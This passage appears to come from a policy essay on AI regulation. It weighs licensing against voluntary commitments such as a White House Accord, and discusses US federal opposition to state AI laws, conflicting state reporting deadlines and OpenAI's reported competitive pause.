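Much of the existing law, including the AI Act's high-risk rules, the revised Product Liability Directive and the New York and Illinois laws, is too new to have shown its effects. A legislature that adds a licensing system now cannot know which gaps those laws would have closed on their own. It may also misjudge the technology, as the 10²⁶ threshold suggests. Licensing delays also cause harm when they hold back an agent that would have found a failing transformer or a missed tumour.

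Who writes the rules also matters. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, favours regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down. A limit that freezes the order of the leading companies greatly benefits the one in front. That is a good reason not to leave the details to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, even if he is sincere.

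The Trump administration has mostly opposed binding rules. In January 2025 it issued an executive order to remove policies it regarded as barriers to American innovation. In another, in December 2025, it called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration argues that the United States must stay ahead of China, and that fifty different sets of state rules would be especially hard on start-ups. Its alternative is the voluntary White House Accord.

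The complaint about conflicting state laws has some merit, since California and New York set different deadlines for reporting the same incident. But a single federal law would remove the conflict just as well as having no laws, and OpenAI supports the three state laws as a path towards a federal framework. The argument about China is strongest against a unilateral cap on capability, but weak against requiring permissions, logs and stop controls for agents in power stations, because these do not slow the training of any model.

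Voluntary commitments can at least change quickly. Auditors, for example, were on the Accord's agenda within three months of its signing. But such commitments are less reliable when keeping them would hurt a company. According to Constantin, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI gives this as a reason for shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind.
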